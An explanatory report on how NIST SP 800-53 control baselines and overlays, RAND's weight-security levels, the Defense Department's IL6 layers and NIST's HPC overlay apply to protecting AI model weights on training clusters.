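# NIST SP 800-53 control overlays for AI model infrastructure: what they add to high-security baselines

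## How controls, baselines and overlays work

NIST Special Publication 800-53 (SP 800-53) is the US government's catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published it since 2005. A control is one numbered security requirement, such as AC-2, Account Management. An organisation rarely needs the whole catalogue, so it starts from a baseline, a ready-made selection of controls, and adjusts that selection to its own systems. An overlay is a published set of such adjustments for one kind of system, technology or threat.

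Overlays are now appearing for systems such as AI training clusters. These clusters produce and store model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. NIST is drafting a series of overlays for AI systems, and the SL5 Standard for AI Security (2026) is also written as an overlay, for protecting weights that the most capable states might try to steal.

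### Who uses the catalogue

US federal agencies must apply a minimum set of SP 800-53 controls to federal information and information systems. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the companion volume known as SP 800-53B, traces this requirement to the Federal Information Security Modernization Act and the Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-130. The requirement also applies to private contractors that run systems on an agency's behalf, because those are federal information systems. National security systems fall outside the Act and have their own guidance, though the responsible officials may select SP 800-53 controls for them.

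An AI company that keeps its own weights on its own cluster, and does no work for a federal agency there, has no such duty. Like many kinds of organisation, it can use the catalogue voluntarily. Texas A&M System, for example, is a non-federal user that follows the original closely. Its *Updated Security Control Standards Catalog, September 2025* (2025) aligned the university system's catalogue with SP 800-53 Release 5.2.0 a week after NIST finalised that release, and adopted NIST's format of padding control numbers with zeros.

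Release 5.2.0 added one control, SA-24, and two enhancements, SA-15(13) and SI-2(7), according to NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), which the agency still updates. NIST (2025) reissued SP 800-53B alongside the release without changes, so the 2020 baselines still apply.

### The parts of a control

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, NIST's control catalogue, sorts controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for access control and CP for contingency planning. AC-2, Account Management, has all the parts of a control that matter for overlays.

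A control's statement sets out what the control requires. Among other things, AC-2 requires an organisation to decide which types of account it allows and to review existing accounts at regular intervals. The length of the interval is a parameter, a blank in the control's text that the organisation or an overlay must fill in. NIST calls a blank an assignment if the organisation can choose any value, and a selection if it must pick from a list. The part of AC-2 on temporary and emergency accounts has both. The organisation selects whether the system removes or disables such an account, and assigns the time after which it does so.

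According to NIST, once an organisation fills in a blank in a control, the value becomes a permanent part of that control. Two organisations can therefore both implement AC-2 even if one reviews its accounts every week and the other once a year.

A discussion follows the statement and explains the requirement without adding to it. The discussion for AC-2, for example, lists account types such as guest, emergency and service accounts. Earlier revisions of the catalogue called this part supplemental guidance, and overlays still use that term for text they add to explain how a control applies.

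Control enhancements strengthen a base control, and each is identified by a number in brackets after the control's identifier. AC-2 has thirteen, one of which NIST has withdrawn and incorporated into the base control's statement. AC-2(3) covers disabling accounts, and AC-2(12) covers monitoring accounts for atypical usage. An enhancement builds on its base control, so AC-2(12) makes little sense for an organisation that has not implemented AC-2.

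### Impact ratings and the three baselines

Before choosing a baseline, an organisation rates the harm that a security failure would do, using NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199). It rates the loss of confidentiality (someone reads information they should not), integrity (someone alters it when they should not) and availability (nobody can use it) separately as low, moderate or high. Low means a limited adverse effect on the organisation's operations or assets, or on individuals. Moderate means a serious effect (Route Fifty, *NIST completes new security standard*, 2003), and high means a severe or catastrophic one. Federal agencies must rate their systems this way, but NIST lets state, local and tribal governments and private operators of critical infrastructure use the ratings as they see fit.

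The highest of the three ratings then decides the impact level of the whole system, a rule that NIST calls the high water mark:

*system impact = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)*

The owner of a server that holds an unreleased model's weights might rate confidentiality high, integrity moderate and availability low, since a day's outage would do little harm. The system is still high-impact, because the highest of the three ratings sets the overall level. NIST justifies this rule by saying that a compromise of one objective usually ends up affecting the others.

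Each impact level has its own baseline in SP 800-53B. myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, an online index of the catalogue, lists 149 entries in the low baseline and 370 in the high one. Secureframe, a compliance vendor, gives 287 for the moderate baseline. All three totals include enhancements.

| Baseline | Systems it is for | Controls and enhancements |
|---|---|---|
| Low | All three ratings are low | 149 |
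| Moderate | At least one rating is moderate, none is high | 287 |
| High | At least one rating is high | 370 |

Much of the growth from one baseline to the next comes from enhancements NIST adds to existing controls. AC-2, for example, accounts for one entry in the low baseline, seven in the moderate and nine in the high.

Many enhancements appear in no baseline, including AC-3(2), Dual Authorization, which requires two people to approve an action, and AC-4(7), One-way Flow Mechanisms. Both look like obvious candidates for a system that guards model weights. They are absent because NIST had in mind a general-purpose, networked system shared by several users. NIST also lists conditions that the baselines do not address, including insider threats, classified information, links between different security domains, and advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled and well-funded attackers who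 work on a target for a long time. Where any of these conditions holds, NIST expects the organisation to need further controls from the catalogue.

Developers of frontier AI models face at least the insiders and the persistent attackers, so the high baseline is only a starting point for them. The same reasoning underlies stricter government regimes such as Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that hold information classified up to Secret.

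### Tailoring and overlays

Tailoring is the process of adjusting a baseline. NIST defines it through six activities:

- designating common controls, which one provider implements and many systems inherit
- applying scoping considerations, which can show that a control does not apply
- selecting compensating controls in place of controls that the organisation cannot use
- assigning values to parameters
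- supplementing the baseline with more controls and enhancements
- adding detail on how to implement a control.

NIST gives extra physical security in place of a device lock as an example of a compensating control.

Scoping can relax some of the requirements that the high water mark imposes. If a system is high-impact only because of confidentiality, its owner may downgrade controls that support only availability, provided that a risk assessment supports the change and the information stays as well protected as before. NIST lists 39 controls and enhancements as candidates for downgrading that support only availability, compared with ten that support only confidentiality and seven that support only integrity. The owner of the weight server above could use scoping to drop some requirements for alternate sites and spare telecommunications lines, while keeping every control that prevents disclosure.

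An organisation may not remove controls arbitrarily or remove any that a law or regulation requires. It must account for every control in its chosen baseline and record its reasons for each removal in the system's security plan.

An overlay is tailoring done once for a whole community, rather than by one organisation for its own systems. NIST considers overlays inappropriate for an individual system. They can be written for sectors, technologies, operating environments or types of threat, and NIST's examples include insiders and advanced persistent threats. An overlay doesn't have to come from the government, since NIST says one can appear in an industry standard. Its users may still have to tailor the result to a particular system.

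NIST defines "overlay" more broadly than the word suggests. An overlay's writers may tailor a baseline into a complete list of controls and enhancements, with parameter values and other details filled in. They may also derive the overlay "independently of control baselines", which NIST says is common for very specific circumstances, such as the protection of classified information. NIST (2026) repeats both possibilities in a draft outline for its AI overlays. An overlay can therefore be a short list of changes that must be read with the baseline, or a complete list that a reader can use alone. The complete kind is close to a restated baseline, which is a standard that prints its full list of requirements instead of only the changes.

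### An example with five controls

A little notation makes the dependence on the baseline easier to see. Call the starting baseline *B*. An overlay then consists of a set *R* of controls to remove, a set *A* of controls and enhancements to add, a list *P* of parameter values and a list *G* of guidance. Applying it gives

*result = (B without R) together with A,*

after which the organisation fills in the values from *P* and attaches the guidance from *G* to the controls concerned.

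Consider a hypothetical baseline with five controls: AC-2, AC-3, AC-18, AU-6 and SC-7. A hypothetical overlay for a weight store removes AC-18, Wireless Access, because the store has no wireless equipment and NIST treats a technology-specific control as applicable only where the system uses or needs that technology. The overlay adds AC-3(2), Dual Authorization, and SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration. It also sets the interval for AC-2 account reviews to 30 days and adds a note to SC-7, Boundary Protection, that the weight store needs its own boundary.

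A second baseline, Y, differs in one control. It has CP-9, System Backup, where X has SC-7.

| Control | The overlay's change | Result from X | Result from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-2, Account Management | Reviews every 30 days | Required, 30 days | Required, 30 days |
| AC-3, Access Enforcement | None | Required | Required |
| AC-3(2), Dual Authorization | Added | Required | Required |
| AC-18, Wireless Access | Removed | Not required | Not required |
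| AU-6, Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting | None | Required | Required |
| CP-9, System Backup | None | Not required | Required |
| SC-7, Boundary Protection | Guidance attached | Required, with guidance | Not required; the guidance has nothing to attach to |
| SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration | Added | Required | Required, without its base control |

Both results have six entries, so an auditor who only counted them would miss the difference. The overlay is sound for X but incomplete for Y, because the organisation that started from Y must prevent exfiltration across a boundary that nothing on its list requires it to build.

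NIST's draft outline allows an AI overlay to include an enhancement without the base control, on the assumption that the organisation has already implemented the base control in the underlying IT system. This keeps the overlay short, but its user must check that the base control is in place.

The amount of work also depends on the organisation's existing baseline. The diff lists what the overlay requires beyond that baseline, so it would be one entry shorter for an organisation that already had dual authorisation. A complete overlay doesn't depend on the baseline because it lists every required control, but it is a much longer document.

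Overlays can also conflict when an organisation applies more than one. If one overlay removes AC-18 and another adds it, the result depends on which the organisation applies last. If they set different review intervals for AC-2, the notation provides no way to choose between them. NIST suggests that overlay writers address such conflicts in their tailoring guidance, but it gives no general rule for resolving them.

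### What AI infrastructure has to protect

FIPS 199 measures how much harm a breach would do. It does not cover who the attacker is, which matters a great deal for model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, does cover this, based in part on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

RAND concentrated on weights because they are the product of all the computing power, data and algorithmic improvements that went into a model. A rival needs all three to rebuild the weights, but a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which may be possible to work out from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND estimated in 2024 that running it would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief can then use the model without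 restriction or monitoring.

A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so copying them without authorisation is easier to notice or block than stealing a document. Most people who work with a model do not need to read the weights in full, so a developer can give them an interface that answers queries but resists copying.

The other assets are harder to secure or less exclusive to the developer. Training code describes the architecture, which many researchers need to know and which is small enough for an engineer to remember. Training data often come from public sources or commercial aggregators, so the developer seldom has sole control of them. Accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations, are expensive and must also hold the weights in memory while a model runs, so the weights could be copied from them. Staff access affects the security of all these assets. RAND's list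 of 38 ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and planting job candidates, and its experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

RAND then defined five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the attacker that a system at that level can probably stop.

| Level | Attack it is meant to stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack at random |
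| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority or untargeted operations |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | The most capable states, on the targets they want most |

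The levels are cumulative, so an SL4 system includes all the measures of SL1 to SL3. To decide where each measure belongs, RAND asked experts to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each kind of theft was for each class of attacker. RAND generally placed a measure at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the theft it guards against, then adjusted the lists after further consultation.

The experts agreed far more about the weaker attackers than about those of SL4 and SL5, where much of the evidence is secret, so the estimates for the upper levels are less reliable. The scores also reflect a judgement of what was feasible in 2024, and RAND expected some of them to change substantially. Its scale covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, so a high level does not rule out tampering with the training data, which would be a loss of integrity under FIPS 199.

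RAND described its measures in plain words and did not offer them as a complete standard or a compliance regime. Some translate directly into SP 800-53. At SL3, for example, RAND calls for several parties to authorise sensitive interactions with weights, which is close to AC-3(2), an enhancement that none of NIST's three baselines includes. Other measures have no obvious counterpart, such as RAND's call at SL4 for hardware that limits how fast data can leave the weight store. No control in the catalogue specifically covers this, so an overlay would probably have to express it as supplemental guidance to a broader requirement such as SC-7(10).

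## What existing high-security baselines require

The US government already runs systems that it expects insiders and foreign intelligence services to attack, and it protects them with far more than NIST's high baseline. The Defense Department's Impact Level 6 (IL6) is the set of requirements closest to what a store of model weights needs.

IL6 combines layers of controls maintained by different bodies. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an early web draft of the SL5 Standard's controls, starts from IL6 and lists its parts as FedRAMP High, CNSSI 1253, the Classified Information Overlay and the Defense Department's cloud additions, known as FedRAMP+. All of them build on NIST's high baseline. Each layer is an overlay in NIST's broad sense, because it adjusts the controls selected in the layer below for a narrower group of systems.

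### The layers of Impact Level 6

NIST's high baseline is the foundation, and the requirements layered on top of it partly fill its gaps on insiders, persistent attackers and classified information.

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, assesses cloud services that federal agencies want to use. As of 2026, it names its baselines by class instead of by impact. FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection (SC)*, which uses Release 5.2.0 of NIST's catalogue, assigns controls to Class B, C or D. Class D appears to be the former High baseline renamed, since it alone contains SC-3, SC-7(21) and SC-12(1), which NIST selects only for high-impact systems.

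Class D also goes beyond NIST's high baseline by including SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration, and SC-7(20), which requires the ability to isolate chosen components from the rest of a running system. But FedRAMP leaves many blanks for the cloud provider to fill. A shorter FedRAMP page, *System and Communications Protection*, has guidance for only two controls, SC-7 and SC-13 (Cryptographic Protection).

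CNSSI 1253, *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), is an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body that sets security rules for systems such as those of the military and the intelligence agencies. The July 2022 edition replaced one from 2014. CNSS starts from NIST's baselines, adds controls, and gives a reason for most of the additions, such as insider threat or advanced persistent threat. It assumes that insider threats exist and that persistent attackers may already be inside the systems. CNSS describes its baselines as minimum, not complete, protection against these threats.

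CNSS covers classified information in a separate overlay, the Classified NSS Overlay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents* lists it as Attachment 5 to CNSSI 1253E, under the title "Classified Systems Overlay". Like other CNSS overlays, it includes questions that an organisation uses to determine whether it applies. CNSS overlays can also contain control extensions, which can change a control more than a parameter value can by adding functions, changing the required strength of its mechanism or limiting how it can be implemented.

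The last layer comes from the Defense Department's Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide. myctrl.tools' *DoD SRG vRev 5*, an unofficial index of that guide, marks the impact levels at which each control applies. Counting its entries gives the size of each level:

| Selection | Controls and enhancements from SP 800-53 |
|---|---|
| NIST high baseline | 370 |
| IL4 High | 419 |
| IL5 | 578 |
| IL6 | 611 |

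The totals exaggerate some of the differences. Of the 159 entries that IL5 adds to IL4 High, 32 are enhancements of one control, SA-8, and each covers a single engineering principle, such as reduced complexity. Many of the 33 entries found only at IL6 concern classified information, such as SC-7(26), which covers the connections of classified systems.

In addition to its overlays, IL6 includes six department requirements that have no number in NIST's catalogue. They cover areas such as data location, the provider's personnel and authentication with the department's digital certificates.

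As an example, the table lists the SC-7 (Boundary Protection) entries that each layer adds to the layers below it. The CNSS row assumes high ratings for confidentiality and integrity.

| Layer | Edition | New SC-7 entries | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST high baseline | SP 800-53B, 2020 (reissued 2025) | SC-7, (3), (4), (5), (7), (8), (18), (21) | 8 |
| FedRAMP High | Class D, 2026 | (10), (12), (20) | 11 |
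| CNSSI 1253 | July 2022 | (9), (11), (13), (14), (15), (25), (28), (29) | 19 |
| Classified Information Overlay | Attachment 5 to CNSSI 1253E | (26) | 20 |
| Defense Department cloud additions | Requirements guide, Revision 5 | None | 20 |

All 20 entries appear in the IL6 list. The source of SC-7(26) is inferred from its subject and its absence from the layers below. SC-7(20) must come from FedRAMP, because neither NIST's high baseline nor CNSSI 1253 selects it.

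The layers do not all follow the same release of the catalogue. CNSSI 1253 is three years older than Release 5.2.0, and none of the three items NIST added in that release appears in the IL6 list.

### Which layer wins a conflict

In the *SL5 Control Catalog*, each layer takes precedence over those before it, in the order FedRAMP High, CNSSI 1253, Classified Information Overlay, FedRAMP+. For a parameter, the rule is:

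*value at IL6 = the value from the last layer that sets one*

SC-10, Network Disconnect, for example, requires a system to end a network connection when the session ends or after a set period of inactivity. FedRAMP selects SC-10 for Class D but sets no period, so a cloud provider could comply with a 30-minute limit. CNSS sets a maximum of 15 minutes, so if the provider moved up to IL6, it would have to halve its 30-minute limit unless one of the last two layers gave another value.

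If FedRAMP+ hypothetically set the period at 20 minutes, the rule would give 20, even though CNSS's limit is stricter. If FedRAMP+ set it at 10 minutes, there would be no real conflict, because 10 minutes also satisfies CNSS's limit. So the order matters mainly when a later layer is looser, and in that case it weakens the requirement. An organisation that always wants the strictest value needs a different rule.

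Official documents support only part of the order of precedence in the *SL5 Control Catalog*, so it is best treated as a working rule. CNSS states that its instruction takes precedence over NIST's documents for national security systems, but it sets no fixed order for conflicts between overlays. The authorising official, who formally accepts a system's risk, settles those conflicts together with the senior privacy official, after consulting the owners of the information and the system.

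The rule may not always predict what IL6 contains. NIST's high baseline includes IA-12(5), Address Confirmation, which is part of checking a new user's identity. CNSSI 1253 removes it and comes after FedRAMP High in the order, so IL6 should exclude it, but myctrl.tools lists it at IL6. The Defense Department may have put it back, or it may combine the layers' selections and ignore removals. Either way, an organisation cannot work out IL6 from the order alone and has to check the final list.

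The department also appears to leave out some enhancements that CNSS adds purely to protect availability. The IL6 list doesn't include AU-4(1), which moves audit logs to another system, or SC-5(1) to SC-5(3), which address denial-of-service attacks. These omissions matter little for model weights, where theft is a much greater concern than an outage.

CNSS also rejects NIST's high water mark. It keeps the ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability separate and selects controls for each. The starting baseline for the weight server from the previous section, which has a low availability rating, would therefore not include the controls for alternate storage and processing sites. Under NIST's rule, the server's owner would have to remove those controls by scoping.

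This saves the owner work but removes some useful protection. CNSS requires CM-6(2), Respond to Unauthorized Changes, only for systems with high integrity, so the server would not need it. But an attacker who can alter the server's code could make it send out the weights, so a loss of integrity could cause a loss of confidentiality. An owner who uses CNSS's method would do better to rate the server's integrity as high. This problem does not arise at IL6, where the list includes CM-6(2) anyway.

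### Six controls compared

Six controls are especially relevant to model weights. They cover the system's boundary, the data that crosses it and the software that runs inside it.

| Control | NIST high | FedRAMP High | IL6 | Blank to fill in | Value fixed by a later layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC-7, Boundary Protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whether to separate public-facing parts physically or logically | None, but FedRAMP's guidance accepts logical separation |
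| SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration | No | Yes | Yes | How often to test for exfiltration | None |
| SC-7(21), Isolation of System Components | Yes | Yes | Yes | Which components to isolate, and for which missions or business functions | None |
| SC-8(1), Cryptographic Protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whether to prevent disclosure, detect changes or both | Both (CNSS) |
| CM-7(5), Authorized Software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Which programs may run, and how often to review the list | Review at least once a year (CNSS); the programs stay open |
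| SI-7(15), Code Authentication | Yes | Yes | Yes | Which software and firmware to authenticate | CNSS fixes a similar blank in CM-14, Signed Components, to cover any software or firmware |

The FedRAMP entries for CM-7(5) and SI-7(15) are inferred from the IL4 High list, which builds on FedRAMP High. CNSS's values apply at IL6 unless one of the last two layers replaces them.

The three baselines differ little in which of the six controls they select. NIST's high baseline lacks only SC-7(10). CNSS adds that control at every confidentiality level, including low, and cites insiders and persistent attackers as the reason.

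The parameters left blank matter more. SC-7(10) requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and to test whether data can get out, but neither FedRAMP nor CNSS sets how often. An organisation could test once every five years and still follow the text. SC-7(21) is even looser, since a developer could isolate its payroll system, leave its weight store on the main research network and claim to have implemented the control. An assessor might well object, but would have to base the objection on the developer's risk assessment, because the control does not identify the weight store as something to isolate.

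SC-8(1) is the most complete of the six. CNSS requires the encryption to both prevent disclosure and detect changes, so an organisation cannot choose only one.

CNSS can set this value for every national security system because the right value depends little on what the system does. It could hardly do the same for SC-7(21), because the components that need isolation differ between systems. An overlay for one kind of system can name those components, as the SL5 Standard does for stored weights.

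### What the baselines assume about people

IL6 protects government information that cleared staff handle, so it includes four personnel requirements that no lower level has. MA-5(2) to MA-5(4) cover the clearances and citizenship of maintenance workers and the use of foreign nationals, and PS-3(1) covers screening for access to classified information.

A private developer cannot meet these requirements by itself, since only the government can grant a clearance. It can run its own background checks, but it has no access to the government records that a clearance investigation uses. Citizenship rules would also exclude many researchers at AI companies. If a developer used IL6 as a voluntary standard, it would have to replace these controls or mark them as inapplicable, and the replacements might be weaker.

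Other controls found only at IL6 carry over more easily because they don't depend on whether the government has classified the information. They include continuous guards (PE-3(3)), protection against information leaking through electromagnetic signals (PE-19), and surveys for hidden surveillance devices (RA-6).

AC-3(2), Dual Authorization, also appears only at IL6, although RAND calls for a similar measure starting at SL3. A developer that adopted IL5 would have almost 580 controls and enhancements, but not this one.

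Who makes the decisions also differs. In a government cloud, separate organisations may own the information and operate the system. CNSS has the owner set the impact level and an authorising official accept the remaining risk. An AI developer usually owns the weights, runs the cluster and uses the results. If it follows the baselines voluntarily, it sets its own ratings, approves its own exceptions and resolves conflicts between overlays itself. The written controls are the same, but no one outside the company has to agree that it has applied them properly.

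IL6 covers information only up to Secret, one level below Top Secret, so it is not the government's highest level of protection. A developer that expects top-priority operations by the most capable states, the threat that defines SL5, cannot assume that IL6 is enough.

### How far they fit a training cluster

NIST's baselines assume that information stays useful for days or weeks, that systems have several users and that some users are not allowed to see everything. These assumptions hold for model weights. The baselines also assume that an organisation has the staff and money to implement the controls. Large AI developers do, but NIST warns that small organisations may not.

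The baseline assumes that systems are general-purpose, but a training cluster does one kind of work, and its accelerators exchange far more data with each other than with the outside world. The cluster's owner therefore has to tailor the baseline by deciding what each control means for this hardware.

CNSS requires encryption of all information stored on any system component or media. This protects model weights if someone steals a drive, but it does not protect them in accelerator memory. Accelerators need usable weights in memory to train or run a model, often for weeks at a time.

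The baselines also have no equivalent of RAND's limit on how fast data can leave the weight store. Such a limit could delay the theft of a very large file for months, but a two-page memo could still get out in under a second. Government baselines have to protect documents of every size, so they have little reason to include a rate limit.

CNSS requires system backups (CP-9) at least weekly unless the organisation's contingency plan sets another interval. Although recent backups are useful for most government data, each backup of model weights is another complete copy that someone could steal. Encrypting backups, as CP-9(8) requires, reduces this risk, but the developer must then protect the keys as carefully as the weights.

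During training, accelerators exchange data constantly over dedicated links, and any delay leaves expensive hardware idle. On a plain reading, SC-8(1) covers this traffic, because it applies to information during transmission and has no exception for links inside a cluster. A developer would then have to use hardware that can encrypt at full speed, accept slower training, or argue that physical protection of the machine room compensates for unencrypted links. NIST's tailoring rules allow that argument, but neither FedRAMP nor CNSS settles whether it would be good enough for weights.

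SC-7 is similarly open to interpretation because it requires monitoring at "key internal managed interfaces" but leaves the organisation to decide which ones are key. The organisation could include the links between accelerators, the connection between the cluster and its storage, both, or neither.

NIST's scoping rules may widen the gap, because a control applies only to components that provide or support the function it covers. For example, NIST says organisations typically apply audit controls to components that can keep audit records, and not necessarily to every user's device. An accelerator holds the model's weights in its memory but may have little ability to record who read that memory, so its owner could reasonably conclude that audit controls do not apply to it.

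CNSS is stricter and does not let an organisation drop a control merely because it cannot implement it. The organisation must instead document the shortfall and its risks. But CNSS applies SC-7(12), Host-based Protection, only to components "capable of supporting" it, so whether that control applies still depends on what the component can do.

CM-7(5) requires an organisation to list the programs that may run and block everything else. CNSS requires a review of the list at least once a year, which suits an office where staff use the same software all year. An AI researcher, however, may write or change several training scripts in a day. If the list includes each script, someone has to approve every edit. Listing only the interpreter, the program that runs the scripts, would allow any script to run, including one that copies the model weights.

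SI-7(15) and CM-14 together require a developer to check that software is authentic and carries an approved signature before anyone installs it. Signing code automatically after a colleague has reviewed it would keep the delay from these checks short, but the protection would then depend on the quality of the review. A reviewer who sees dozens of changes a day could easily miss a malicious one.

CNSS's change-management rules also suit a slower pace. CM-3(4) requires that a security representative have a vote on changes, and CM-3(7) requires a monthly review of changes to high-integrity systems. A monthly review could help investigators learn how a theft happened, but it would come too late to stop a script that copies the weights the day someone adds it.

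CM-4(1) partly addresses this problem by requiring organisations to test changes in a separate environment before they reach the working system. Researchers can test much of their code there on small models that are not worth stealing. But many experiments, such as fine-tuning the model or studying its behaviour, need the full model, so new code has to run next to the weights.

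## NIST's overlay for high-performance computing

NIST's Special Publication 800-234 is an overlay for high-performance computing (HPC) systems, which connect many computers, called nodes, over fast networks so that they can work on one calculation. It is the closest thing NIST has published to an overlay for an AI training cluster. HPC systems pose many of the same problems as training clusters, since their users write their own programs and security checks can slow their work.

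### Status and starting point

NIST issued a draft of the overlay on 1 May 2025, extended the comment period to 4 August and published the final version on 4 May 2026, according to its project news page, *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*. The 17 contributors came from organizations including NIST, national laboratories, the Defense Department, NASA and universities. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) built the overlay on NIST's moderate baseline and tailored 60 controls.

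The draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), has the same baseline and the same stated number of tailored controls. It lists the 287 controls and enhancements in the moderate baseline and adds AC-10, Concurrent Session Control, which limits how many sessions a user can have open at once, for a total of 288. It has 61 tailored entries, so the stated total of 60 probably leaves out AC-10.

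Of those 61 entries, 24 have supplemental guidance and the other 37 have only a discussion. The remaining 227 entries apply as they do in the baseline. The draft removes nothing, although it describes SC-15, on collaborative computing devices such as video-conferencing equipment, as generally not applicable to HPC. It lists every control by number but prints only the changes, so users also need SP 800-53.

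### The four zones

SP 800-234 depends on an earlier NIST guide, SP 800-223, *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024). That guide divides a supercomputer into four zones by function. Each zone runs different software, so each can have its own security guidance. Guo gave this reason in HPCwire's *Top HPC Players Creating New Security Architecture Amid Neglect* (2023) and added that this approach would spare operators from applying one set of guidance to every node.

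*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft numbered SP 800-239, applies the same zones to AI data centres. The table maps a training cluster onto the zones and shows where the model weights would usually be.

| Zone | In a supercomputer | In a training cluster | Where the weights are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Login nodes, web portals and data transfer nodes | Researchers' logins, incoming training data and, if the cluster also serves users, a gateway for their requests | In transit, if someone exports them |
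| Management | Job scheduler, configuration, logs and monitoring | The same, with more monitoring | Normally absent, but administrators here can reach the other zones |
| Computing | Compute nodes on a fast network, some with accelerators | Densely packed accelerators that train or run the model | In accelerator memory |
| Data storage | Large shared file systems and archives | Training data, checkpoints and finished models | In files |

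A checkpoint is a copy of the model that a training job saves at intervals, so that it can resume after a failure.

Only the access zone connects directly to outside networks. Operators usually build separate physical networks for management and for calculation, which makes each kind of traffic easier to monitor.

The boundaries between zones can still be weak. In some configurations, an attacker with full administrator rights on one compute node may have the same rights in every zone. Guo and colleagues also warn that an attacker who controls a machine that can mount the storage system (attach it as if it were a local disk) has complete control of the data there. On a training cluster, that data would include every stored checkpoint.

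### Security against speed

HPC users may value security only if it does not noticeably slow their work, and operators spend most of their money on computing power rather than security tools. Security and performance also conflict for technical reasons.

A firewall that inspects every packet can slow large transfers, so many sites do not put one in front of their data transfer nodes. Compute nodes often read each other's memory directly, which is fast because it can bypass the kernel, the core of the operating system. But bypassing the kernel also skips its security checks.

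The amount of stored data also makes malware scanning difficult. HPC file systems hold petabytes and sometimes exabytes, while most malware scanners are designed for a single machine. A hypothetical scanner that read 10 gigabytes per second would need about 28 hours for one petabyte and more than three years for an exabyte. A faster scanner would leave less of the storage system's bandwidth for running jobs.

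SP 800-223 offers three remedies: measure how much each security tool slows the system, build security into the original design, and apply different rules to different types of node. The overlay mainly develops the third.

### How the overlay changes controls

**Logging.** AU-2, Event Logging, requires an organisation to decide which types of event its system records and to explain why those are enough for a later investigation. The draft overlay by Guo and colleagues advises operators to look for duplicate records, and it allows them to log fewer types of event if the risk is tolerable. For example, if a job starts on 5,000 nodes, each node may record the same start, and handling those records takes capacity away from the job.

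The draft also ranks the zones by how detailed their logs should be, following guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The management zone comes first, followed by the access, storage and computing zones. This makes sense for a supercomputer, since whoever controls the management zone controls the rest. On a training cluster, however, the two lowest-ranked zones hold the weights. After a theft, investigators might be able to see that an administrator logged in, but not which program read a checkpoint.

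AC-2, Account Management, requires an organisation to specify who may use a system and with what privileges. The draft overlay tightens this with rules for each zone. Only administrators may log in to the management and storage zones, and ordinary users may log in only to compute nodes that the job scheduler has assigned to them. Users can still read and write their files through the mounted file system, so these limits need not slow their work.

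The draft is less strict about users who have already logged in. IA-11, Re-Authentication, requires users to prove their identity again in circumstances the organisation chooses. According to Guo and colleagues, HPC operators often set the time limit to infinity, because a login prompt could interrupt a job that runs for days. The draft suggests compensating measures such as a screen lock, and keeps normal re-authentication for administrators in the management and storage zones.

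Under these rules, an attacker who took over a researcher's session on a compute node could keep it while the job ran and read any files the researcher could, including model weights. The ban on logging in to the storage zone would not prevent this, since the attacker could read the files through the mounted file system.

SC-4, Information in Shared System Resources, requires systems to prevent information from leaking between users through shared resources. The draft applies this to accelerators: systems must clear one user's data from an accelerator before the next user receives it. Otherwise, a new job might be able to read part of the previous job's model from memory.

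Here the overlay makes a general requirement more specific, even though complying slows work somewhat. An accelerator cannot run jobs while it resets, and SP 800-223 advises operators to balance clearing nodes against keeping them busy. A developer with its own cluster would benefit too, such as when a low-security experiment follows a job that used its most valuable model. But SC-4 covers only the handover between users, so it does not stop someone from copying weights while a job runs.

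SI-7 (Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity) requires an organisation to use tools that detect unauthorised changes. The draft limits the control to system software, firmware and information, and excludes anything that users install or manage themselves. It also notes that regularly checking an entire HPC file system is infeasible.

This reinterpretation could exclude model weights from SI-7. A checkpoint written by a researcher's job would probably count as user-managed information, in which case SI-7 would not require anyone to check it for tampering. A developer could fix this without scanning everything by recording a hash for each checkpoint, which is a short value calculated from the file's contents. If someone changed the file, its hash would no longer match the recorded one.

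SC-28, Protection of Information at Rest, requires an organisation to protect the stored information it specifies. The draft overlay lets operators protect each storage system differently, according to the risk and the effect on performance, but leaves the encryption requirement in SC-28(1) unchanged. Guo and colleagues point out that encrypting a whole file system does not separate its users from each other. Encrypting data for each user or group separates them and also keeps out administrators who lack the key. SP 800-223 highly recommends such fine-grained access where possible, but the draft does not require it.

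Other changes in the draft also go in both directions:

| Control | Baseline requirement | Change in the draft overlay | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM-7(5), Authorized Software | Block every program not on an approved list | Relaxed: users may run their own software if the system's mission allows it | The list would need constant updates |
| PE-11, Emergency Power | Provide short-term backup power | Relaxed: optional in the computing zone | Backup power is expensive at this scale, and interrupted jobs can restart |
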